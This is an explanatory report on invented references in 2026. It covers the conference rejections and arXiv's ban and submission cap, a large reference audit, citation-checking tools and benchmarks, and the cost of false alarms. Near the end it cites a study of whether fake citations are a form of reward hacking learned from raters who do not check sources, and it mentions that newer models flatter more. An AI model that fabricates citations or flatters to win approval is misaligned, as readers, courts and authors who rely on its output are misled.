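Conferences became much stricter in 2026, mostly by rejecting papers before publication. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it was treating invented references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejecting papers that contained them without further review. According to ICLR (2026), software checked every submission's references against several databases and the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, checked the flagged references, and then the programme chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

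ACL went further and rejected papers it had already accepted. Reviewers had found many invented references earlier in the process, but a check of the final versions found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. Senior organisers confirmed each case by hand. ACL said it made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the false reference. The chairs expressed regret, as some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

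The problem still seems to be growing. Sakai and colleagues found 32 affected papers in the main programme and Findings at ACL 2025, less than a third as many as at NeurIPS 2025, though the two checks used different methods.

The largest known batches of rejections in 2026 were for breaches of AI rules other than invented references. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another major machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 of their authors had broken the rules on AI when reviewing other people's work. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its track for opinion papers after a detection company judged that AI had written too much of them. It required evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123.

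| Conference in 2026 | Papers rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 779 of 19,525 | All breaches of the rules; no separate figure for invented references |
| ACL | More than 100, already accepted | References to works that do not exist |
| ICML | 497, about 2% of submissions | An author had misused AI as a reviewer |
| NeurIPS, opinion papers | 178, or 18.4% of that track | Too much AI-written text |

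A NeurIPS author has no simple way to dispute a detector's score, whereas an ACL author who thinks the organisers made a mistake can send them the cited paper they couldn't find.

NeurIPS states in its 2026 main conference handbook that invented citations violate its code of conduct. It also lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference.

### Should a conference remove a paper it has accepted?

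Jessica (2026), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attacked the NeurIPS board's statement in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Jessica argues that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results, however few there are and however sound the rest of the paper is. Machine-learning researchers know that language models make things up, Jessica reasons, so those who do not check are showing that accuracy is not a priority for them. Jessica also thinks that tolerating honest mistakes tempts authors to keep taking the risk, and cared less about what happened to the 2025 papers than about making clear that the conference would not accept such errors in future.

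Comparing invented references to invented experimental results goes too far. Jessica describes a friend who gave a chatbot a complete and correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The chatbot added a nonexistent paper, naming the friend as a co-author alongside famous researchers. The friend had never meant to cite it, so the argument in the friend's own paper could not have depended on it. An invented experimental result, by contrast, leaves a paper's own claim without support.

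Ansari makes a better argument against treating these errors as harmless. References also give credit and let readers trace where an idea came from, and false ones do neither, even if the paper's proofs are correct. The nine power engineers, for example, are now credited with an article they did not write.

Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors after acceptance. They argue that reviewers accepted the papers for their contributions, and that authors can already publish corrections in the online archive of ACL papers. They also point out that journal editors may correct references, whereas conferences leave this largely to authors. They would rather give authors software to check references before submitting. ACL's organisers did the opposite later in 2026.

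ACL's approach delayed authors by months and made them go through review again over something that many of them could have fixed in minutes. But it kept the false references out of the proceedings, and the authors can still publish the work. It also deters carelessness better than the NeurIPS board's response, which let authors with false references in their papers keep the full benefit of publication.

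Removing a published paper also deprives readers of its results. That is hard to justify for most of the NeurIPS papers, since 49 of the 53 had only one or two false references. The other four had between 4 and 13, which would give a conference good reason to examine the rest of their content. The paper with 13 was about measuring a language model's uncertainty.

The conference could treat the other 49 papers as a journal could, correcting those whose authors can say which works they meant to cite and revoking the rest. GPTZero's list already identifies the papers and references, so the conference would need to write to 49 groups of authors.

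## arXiv: bans for invented references and a cap on submissions

Many conference and journal papers first appear on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that researchers share before peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields now use it, and it holds nearly 3 million preprints, according to Physics Today.

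arXiv screens papers but does not review them. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a genuine piece of scholarship filed under the right subject, and leave it to readers and journals to decide whether the results are correct. According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), nearly 300 moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, or three to four each. Authors may use AI if they disclose it.

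arXiv had already tightened its entry rules before it turned to invented references. On 31 October 2025 it stopped posting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them, according to Singh (2025). Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, objected that arXiv had given no figures to justify this, and estimated that AI-written papers of other kinds outnumber AI-written reviews almost six to one. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, Gault (2026) reports. Until then an academic email address had been enough.

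### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a new penalty in a thread on X, quoted by FlowingData (2026): arXiv will ban a paper's authors for a year if the paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. arXiv's code of conduct already made every author responsible for everything in a paper, however they had produced it.

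404 Media reported that his examples were invented references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He reasoned that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper".

A leftover chatbot comment is stronger evidence of AI use than an invented reference, which an author may have copied from Google Scholar. Dietterich made no exception for clerical errors. The researchers whose PNAS commentary was retracted said they had used Copilot only to format their references. They could have faced the same ban as someone whose chatbot wrote the whole paper.

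arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report ones it has already posted. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty, and authors can appeal. In CERN Courier (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained that arXiv usually holds all the co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend a collaboration of thousands of physicists over one bad paper. It would ask the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted it, and might suspend that person as well.

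Accounts differ on what happens after the year is up. Dietterich wrote that a banned author's later papers must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A writer at the blog Economist Writing Every Day worried that one missed error could therefore mean a lifetime ban from posting working papers, since a preprint has little purpose once a journal has accepted it. Sigurðsson gave a milder account in July, saying that authors can ask for reinstatement, that only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, points out that arXiv announced the penalty on social media and not on a formal page of its site, which may explain the differing accounts.

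arXiv does not appear to have published how many people it has banned. 澎湃新闻 reports that it banned a group of authors in May, but gives no number and may only be describing the announcement.

### An audit of 111 million references

Critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* warned that arXiv could have to judge thousands of cases, plus appeals. An audit released the same month suggests they were right about the scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including Ginsparg, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections.

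They searched two large scholarly databases for the titles of the cited works and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside references to things like websites and repaired garbled titles, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

A reference that still has no match isn't necessarily invented. It may cite an obscure local journal, or the software may have misread the title. The team therefore did not try to classify individual references. They measured the share without a match in each period from 2020, and found that it had stayed fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They treated that steady share as the background rate of ordinary errors and counted only the excess as invented. They used a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

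$$h_t = u_t - u_0,$$

where $u_t$ is the share of references without a match in month $t$, $u_0$ is the background rate and $h_t$ is the estimated share that AI invented.

For arXiv in August 2025, the estimated share of invented references, $h_t$, was 0.39%, or 3,353 references, which implies about 860,000 references in all that month. If the background rate was 1%, the team would have expected 8,600 references without a match even if nobody had used AI, and would have found 11,953. They could estimate that about 3,353 of those were invented but could not identify which ones, so arXiv could not use this method to ban anybody.

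| Collection | What it holds | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

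If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, where most articles have been peer-reviewed.

Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it is in two respects. They checked only titles, so a real title credited to the wrong authors passed. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake copied often enough would count as real.

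The estimate could be too high if the background rate has risen for reasons unrelated to AI. Databases take time to list new works, so a 2025 paper may have more references without a match than a 2021 paper because its sources are newer. The Google Scholar search should have found many of these newer sources. The team also found more invented references in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. That supports their explanation, though fast-moving fields may both use more AI and cite newer work.

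Audits like this can count real references as fabricated when software misreads a file. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 AI survey papers in which an earlier version of the same study, using text extracted from PDFs, had counted 939 nonexistent citations. The new check used the papers' original source files and found only 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Zhao and colleagues had source files for 61% of the arXiv papers and used text extracted from PDFs for the rest, but their subtraction largely corrects for this error, because software misread PDFs before 2022 too.

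Their figure for PubMed Central still implies about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, some 27 times what the *Lancet* audit found in late 2025. The *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed ID, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both methods show a steep rise from mid-2024, which is better established than the total.

### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting weak papers that also had bad references. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation.

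Journals did little better. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journals near the top of the rankings had fewer invented references than those at the bottom, but rank made no consistent difference among the journals in between.

The invented references are also spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. Between 2020 and August 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. Physics Today reports roughly 24,000 submissions a month, so 3.7% would be nearly 900 papers, most with more than one author. If arXiv applied its rule to all of them, it would ban thousands of people every month, many over a single reference in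 an otherwise ordinary paper. If it bans only a few, the critics in Times Higher Education have a point that selective enforcement will deter little.

The audit can't show whether the ban has worked, because its data end nine months before Dietterich's announcement. Repeating the audit on papers from late 2026 would be a fair test, although better models could also reduce the number of invented references.

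### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit only two papers per calendar month, in any field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools. Before AI, she explained, a person could practically write only so many papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded that limit.

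arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure also brought almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026). arXiv says more of the papers are thin, or slice one study into several articles.

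Dietterich told Gault in a statement that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. He did not give a figure for that proportion.

Rejected papers count toward the cap, so each one uses up half of the month's allowance. This makes sense if the aim is to save moderators' time, since they have to read a paper to reject it. arXiv has also kept its 2024 rule that nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once.

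arXiv nevertheless received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. A cap on each person does not limit the total, which can keep growing as long as more people submit. Imagine 1,000 submitters, of whom 900 send one paper in a month, 60 send two and 40 send five, for a total of 1,220. A cap of two cuts the total to 1,100. If the number of submitters then grows by 15%, the total reaches 1,265, more than before the cap. The real October figure might have been higher still without the cap, but there is no way to tell from one month.

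Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted. A group of five can submit ten papers a month. 澎湃新闻 reports that Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland made the same point to argue that the rule is too weak.

The cap therefore most affects people who work alone, group leaders who used to upload everyone's papers themselves, and anyone whose first two submissions are rejected. It should hardly affect large collaborations. This targeting is partly justified. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are much more common in papers by one author or a small team. They also found that, before 2023, senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62% less than comparable authors. By 2025 these senior authors had caught up, probably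 in part because AI made writing papers faster.

### Punishing a fault or rationing everyone

The ban affects only people who have done something wrong, but someone has to prove it each time. Authors can avoid it by running their references through a checking tool and deleting the chatbot's comments, and can then submit as many worthless papers as the cap allows. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv can find tools, but has difficulty testing and installing them before they go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt.

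The cap requires no proof and takes moderators almost no time to apply. It can also hold back thin papers, even when they contain no invented references or other clear fault. But it does little about invented references, because they are spread across many people who mostly submit only one or two papers. It can restrict a careful author with three good papers and still admit two bad ones from a careless author. Sigurðsson acknowledged that it had slowed the release of some good papers.

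Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the hours volunteers can spare, even though researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get results in days. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University doubts that the cap will hold back research, since two papers a month is already a lot of work. Zādéy is probably right about most people today, but the cap will hold back more of them as the tools improve, so arXiv has good reason to treat it as temporary.

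SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, allows one paper a week, about twice arXiv's limit. Its director, Philip Cohen, said that people sometimes have good reason to upload three papers at once, but that a rapid series is usually a sign of AI-generated work.

Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, argues that rejected papers will go to other platforms and that preprint servers should instead expand their capacity to check papers. Her company could benefit from expanded checking, but her point about rejected papers is sound. Dietterich said arXiv is testing moderation with language models but is far from using it.

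arXiv could also make the allowance depend on an author's record. Everyone would start at two submissions a month, and those whose papers moderators keep accepting could submit more, while repeated rejections would reduce the allowance. Moderators already make these decisions, so it would add little to their work. To close the gap that co-authors can use, arXiv would have to count a paper against everyone listed on it, which would be unworkable for collaborations of thousands but reasonable for a team of three.

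## Can checking keep up with the volume of submissions?

arXiv rations submissions because its moderators have limited time, and courts and journals are short of time too. Software could take over part of the work by checking citations in two steps. It first looks each citation up in a database, to see whether the cited work exists and whether the name, number and date belong together. It then reads the work to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The second step is slower, because it needs the full text and a program that can interpret it.

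### Looking up a citation

Legal citations are easy to look up because each one gives a location, such as a volume and page in a series of law reports. Software can immediately check whether a case begins there and whether its name matches the one cited.

The main free service is Citation Lookup on CourtListener, the database of the non-profit Free Law Project. Anyone can paste in one citation at a time and see the case it leads to. According to Hicks, developers can also send a whole brief through a second version, which compares its citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags the ones it cannot find.

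The service fails to find many real citations. Liu and colleagues used it to check 27,949 citations from 323 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. It could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten, or roughly nine per brief. Most of these gave only a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases. A court that rejected every brief with an unmatched citation would probably turn away most honest lawyers. It could instead ask the filer to attach copies of the nine or so missing cases, which is much less work than attaching all of them.

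CanLII, Canada's main case-law database, is free and covers nearly all court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal observed that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But when Liu and colleagues wrote about it, CanLII did not allow automated access, so open-source programs could not use it to check citations.

Papers are harder to look up because many references have no identifier, so software has to match titles and names. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a small language model to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers, and scores how well each part matches the closest real paper. Users can see which part failed to match, which helps with references that pair a real title with the wrong authors.

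Indexes of papers have gaps too, mostly in books, reports, small journals and very recent work. Searching several indexes fills some of these gaps. A list of known fakes would be a poor substitute for an index of real works. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seldom repeat invented references already in the literature and usually make up new ones.

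### Reading the source

Given the right document, current models are fairly good at telling whether it supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this on recent decisions of New York's highest court. They had a language model write 3,396 short descriptions of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". A quarter were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter contained something the decision did not mention. Seven models each read the full decision and judged the descriptions.

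The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had also picked out the real examples on which the test was modelled. It wrongly accepted 3.5% of the bad descriptions, and the weakest model accepted 19%. All the models caught contradictions more often than additions. On average they accepted 4.3% of the descriptions that contradicted a decision and 15.4% of those that added something to it. The weakest model accepted almost half of the additions.

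Some of these mistakes would do little harm in court. One description called a case an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only a section number of the traffic law, but that section does cover the offence. Most models accepted the description, as most lawyers would.

Only eight inaccurate descriptions got past all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest using several models together. That would catch more bad citations but raise more false alarms. On average, the models wrongly rejected 2.2% of accurate descriptions. If a court queried every description that at least one of the seven rejected, and the models' errors were independent, it would query about 14% of accurate descriptions.

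### The Princeton benchmark

Real briefs seldom come with the cited opinions attached, so a checker has to find the opinions before checking the brief against them. Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a test that covers both steps. It has 1,300 short excerpts, and 1,000 of them come from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of those 1,000, using the five kinds they had found in real filings, from non-existent cases to misrepresented ones. The other 300 excerpts are statements that language models wrote about what real cases held, which the researchers checked by hand.

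They ran five models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without access to CourtListener and web search. With access, a model kept a running list of every citation, quotation and claim, marked each as correct, false or undecided, and took up to 30 steps to settle them. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8 and similar search tools. The table gives recall, the share of the planted errors that each system found. The first column is from the team's earlier summary and the other two from the full paper.

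| Kind of error | GPT-5, earlier summary | GPT-5, paper | Claude Code with Opus 4.8, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Searching made a large difference, since GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors when it could not search. Wrong page citations remained hard to catch, mainly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

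The perfect score on non-existent cases slightly overstates how well the checking works. The researchers invented series of law reports for those citations, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas chatbots usually cite real series. But a made-up number in a real series often leads to some other case whose name doesn't match, and GPT-5 also caught every wrong name. The planted misquotations were harder to detect than many real ones, because each changed only a word or two.

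The systems differed more in their false alarms. Of the passages that GPT-5 flagged, 40.8% contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. Of the 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it often searched beyond CourtListener. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision with only a Westlaw number. CourtListener returned nothing, but GPT-5 found a federal court document online that cited the same case, and correctly accepted the citation. By the same reasoning, it would accept an invented case that had been cited in a ruling, as several were in Hannah Payne's murder case in Georgia.

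These tools would raise many more false alarms per error found on ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than a court would normally see. If the test excerpts had the same mix, GPT-5 caught about 21 of the 25 bad citations in every 100 and wrongly flagged about 30 other passages. Claude Code caught about 16 and wrongly flagged 5. If only one citation in 100 were bad, the same rates would produce nearly 50 false alarms for every error GPT-5 found, and about 10 for every error Claude Code found.

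Thorough checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps on excerpts that typically cited two cases, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected cites more than 1,000 cases. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models are probably more accurate and efficient.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a publisher receives 100,000 papers with 40 references each, and one paper in 277 has an invented reference, the rate that the *Lancet* audit found in early 2026. That makes 361 papers. Suppose also that the publisher's tool finds all of them but wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000, at random. Perfect detection is a generous assumption, and the number of papers, references per paper and rate of false flags are round guesses.

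A sound paper gets through only if the tool makes no mistake on any of its 40 references. If $f$ is the chance of a false alarm on one reference, the share of sound papers that the tool flags is

$$1-(1-f)^{40}.$$

With $f = 0.001$, the tool flags 3.9% of sound papers, or about 3,900, along with the 361 bad ones. Only one flagged paper in 12 is bad. At 10 minutes per paper, staff would need about 710 hours to check them all, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person.

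Most of the tool's flags are wrong, even though it correctly passes 99.9% of real references, because so few papers have the problem. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more fakes would.

| Real references wrongly flagged | Sound papers flagged | Flagged papers that are true cases | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33,000 | 1 in 92 | 5,600 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,900 | 1 in 12 | 710 hours |
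| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | Nearly half | 130 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 9 in 10 | 67 hours |

A plain lookup does worse than any row in the table. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the first search found no match for nearly one reference in 20, and nearly all of those were real works or items such as websites.

The *Lancet* audit did far better, with its software wrongly flagging only about one in 270,000 real references as invented. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, said in an interview on the Chinese news site Huxiu that false alarms had been the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces a great many of them at that scale. His team reduced them partly by leaving out references without a PubMed ID, but a publisher would have to check those too.

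Sakai and colleagues checked language-processing papers and confirmed an invented reference in one out of ten flagged papers, a result close to the example.

In practice, false alarms would cluster in papers that cite old books, local journals or works in other languages. Fewer sound papers would be flagged than if the errors were random, but the same historians and regional specialists would have to defend their references repeatedly.

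Even so, the workload looks manageable. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026. If 3.7% had an invented reference, as the audit of arXiv papers suggests, a tool with one false alarm per 1,000 references would flag about 3,150 papers. Checking each one for 10 minutes would take 525 hours, or less than two hours a month for each of arXiv's nearly 300 moderators. Proving that a cited paper does not exist may take longer, but arXiv could send the flags to the authors first. An author who has read a cited paper can quickly supply a copy.

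### Who screens submissions now

Conferences have gone furthest in checking submissions. ICLR ran every 2026 submission through software and had at least three people look at each paper it flagged. ACL's reviewers caught many invented references, but the conference found more than 100 others only in the final versions of accepted papers.

Authors' own checks are not enough either. Topaz told Huxiu that he had gone over every citation in the commentary that prompted his audit and still missed the false one. He wants journals to check citations automatically before peer review.

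The *Science* journals already use automated tools and report no invented references in their published papers. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a tool that misses a fake before publication would probably miss it again afterwards. It would be more useful to know how many manuscripts the tools stopped and how many authors they wrongly queried.

Most of the tools for checking court filings are still aimed at the people who file them. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that extracts the citations from a document, then checks whether each case is real and supports the text. It takes about eight minutes per document and can use small models that run on a laptop. The team tested it on 26 court filings, all of which contained false citations. Testing it on filings with only valid citations would better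 show how often it wrongly flags an honest lawyer's work.

Liu and colleagues propose that courts run such checks themselves, at or before filing. They point to Los Angeles County, where Stanford researchers helped introduce AI tools that screen default judgments (rulings against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit) for defects. In those cases, there is no opponent to look anything up. An immediate warning that a cited case cannot be found would be more useful to self-represented litigants than a fine six months later, and clerks could spend the time saved helping them.

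Many authors would benefit from the same warning. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

Neither step shows whether a real case is still good law. Lawyers use paid services called citators to find out whether a later court has overturned a decision. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project is building a free citator with help from more than 80 volunteer experts.

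### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

Checking would matter less if models stopped inventing citations, and the best ones may be close to doing so. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of 50 well-known quirks of language models. The researchers ran the original papers' prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, and the newest models hardly ever invented references.

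The September 2026 study is less encouraging. It tested 26 models without web search and found a nearly tenfold gap between the best and the worst. Each developer's smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Only two models ever declined to answer. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of invented references, partly because it answered only about half the time.

These results are compatible if the leading models have improved and the small or free ones lag behind. People without a lawyer tend to use the free ones, and Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT they tested.

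Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Suppose each citation has a 1.23% chance of being false, the lowest rate in that test. A brief with 10 citations then has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a brief with 20 has a 22% chance. A model that makes fewer errors per citation can therefore still produce more briefs with false citations if it cites more cases in each.

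Published papers do not yet show a decline in invented references. According to Tay, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Those papers mostly reflect the tools authors used some months earlier, so they would not show an improvement made in 2026.

How far the rate can fall depends on why models invent references. If they simply don't know the reference, larger models and better search should fix it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the possibility that tuning causes the problem. Developers tune models on people's judgments of their answers, and someone who doesn't look up the citations will rate a false one as highly as a real one. Tuning would then teach the model to invent references, and a larger model would not help. The study tests the two explanations by comparing versions of the same model from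 before and after each stage of tuning.

The wording of a prompt also affects which errors appear. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims with no citation. An author who tells a chatbot to cite a source for every sentence may therefore get more false references, though a lookup can catch a false reference more easily than an unsupported claim.

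Better models would make screening less productive. If the share of the 100,000 papers with invented references fell tenfold, to one in 2,770, the tool would find 36 true cases but still flag about 3,900 sound papers, so only one flag in 110 would be right. Staff would spend nearly as many hours to find a tenth as many cases, and they would be likely to start dismissing flags without looking. A publisher would need a tool with far fewer false alarms to keep the checks worthwhile.

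### Why nobody can look up an inventor or an author

An examiner can check a citation by looking it up because it points to something outside the submission. But the claim that Ana Ruiz conceived a nozzle, or that Jason Allen determined what his picture looked like, concerns events in one person's mind and on one person's computer. An examiner can use patent databases to find out that a nozzle is old, but not who thought of a new one. The inventors' names in those databases come from the applicants, so looking up a name only returns the claim the examiner wanted to check.

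AI-detection software does not fill this gap. Nobody can establish the truth in most cases, so nobody can measure how often the software is wrong on real applications. Unlike the publisher in the example, an office could not work out how far to trust the software's flags.

The closest thing to a database would be the AI companies' private records of prompts and responses. Users can often delete these records, and a model run on someone's own computer leaves none with any company. Even a complete log would show what the model produced but not what the person already had in mind.

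Offices could check a random sample of submissions. The US Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year, so asking one applicant in 1,000 for drafts, prompts or working files would mean 500 inquiries. Kent Keirsey's time-lapse video of his cheese picture shows that such evidence can satisfy the office. Honest applicants who had kept nothing would struggle to respond, so the office would have to announce in advance what to keep. The replies would also give it a first rough estimate of how many applicants don't disclose AI use on the form.
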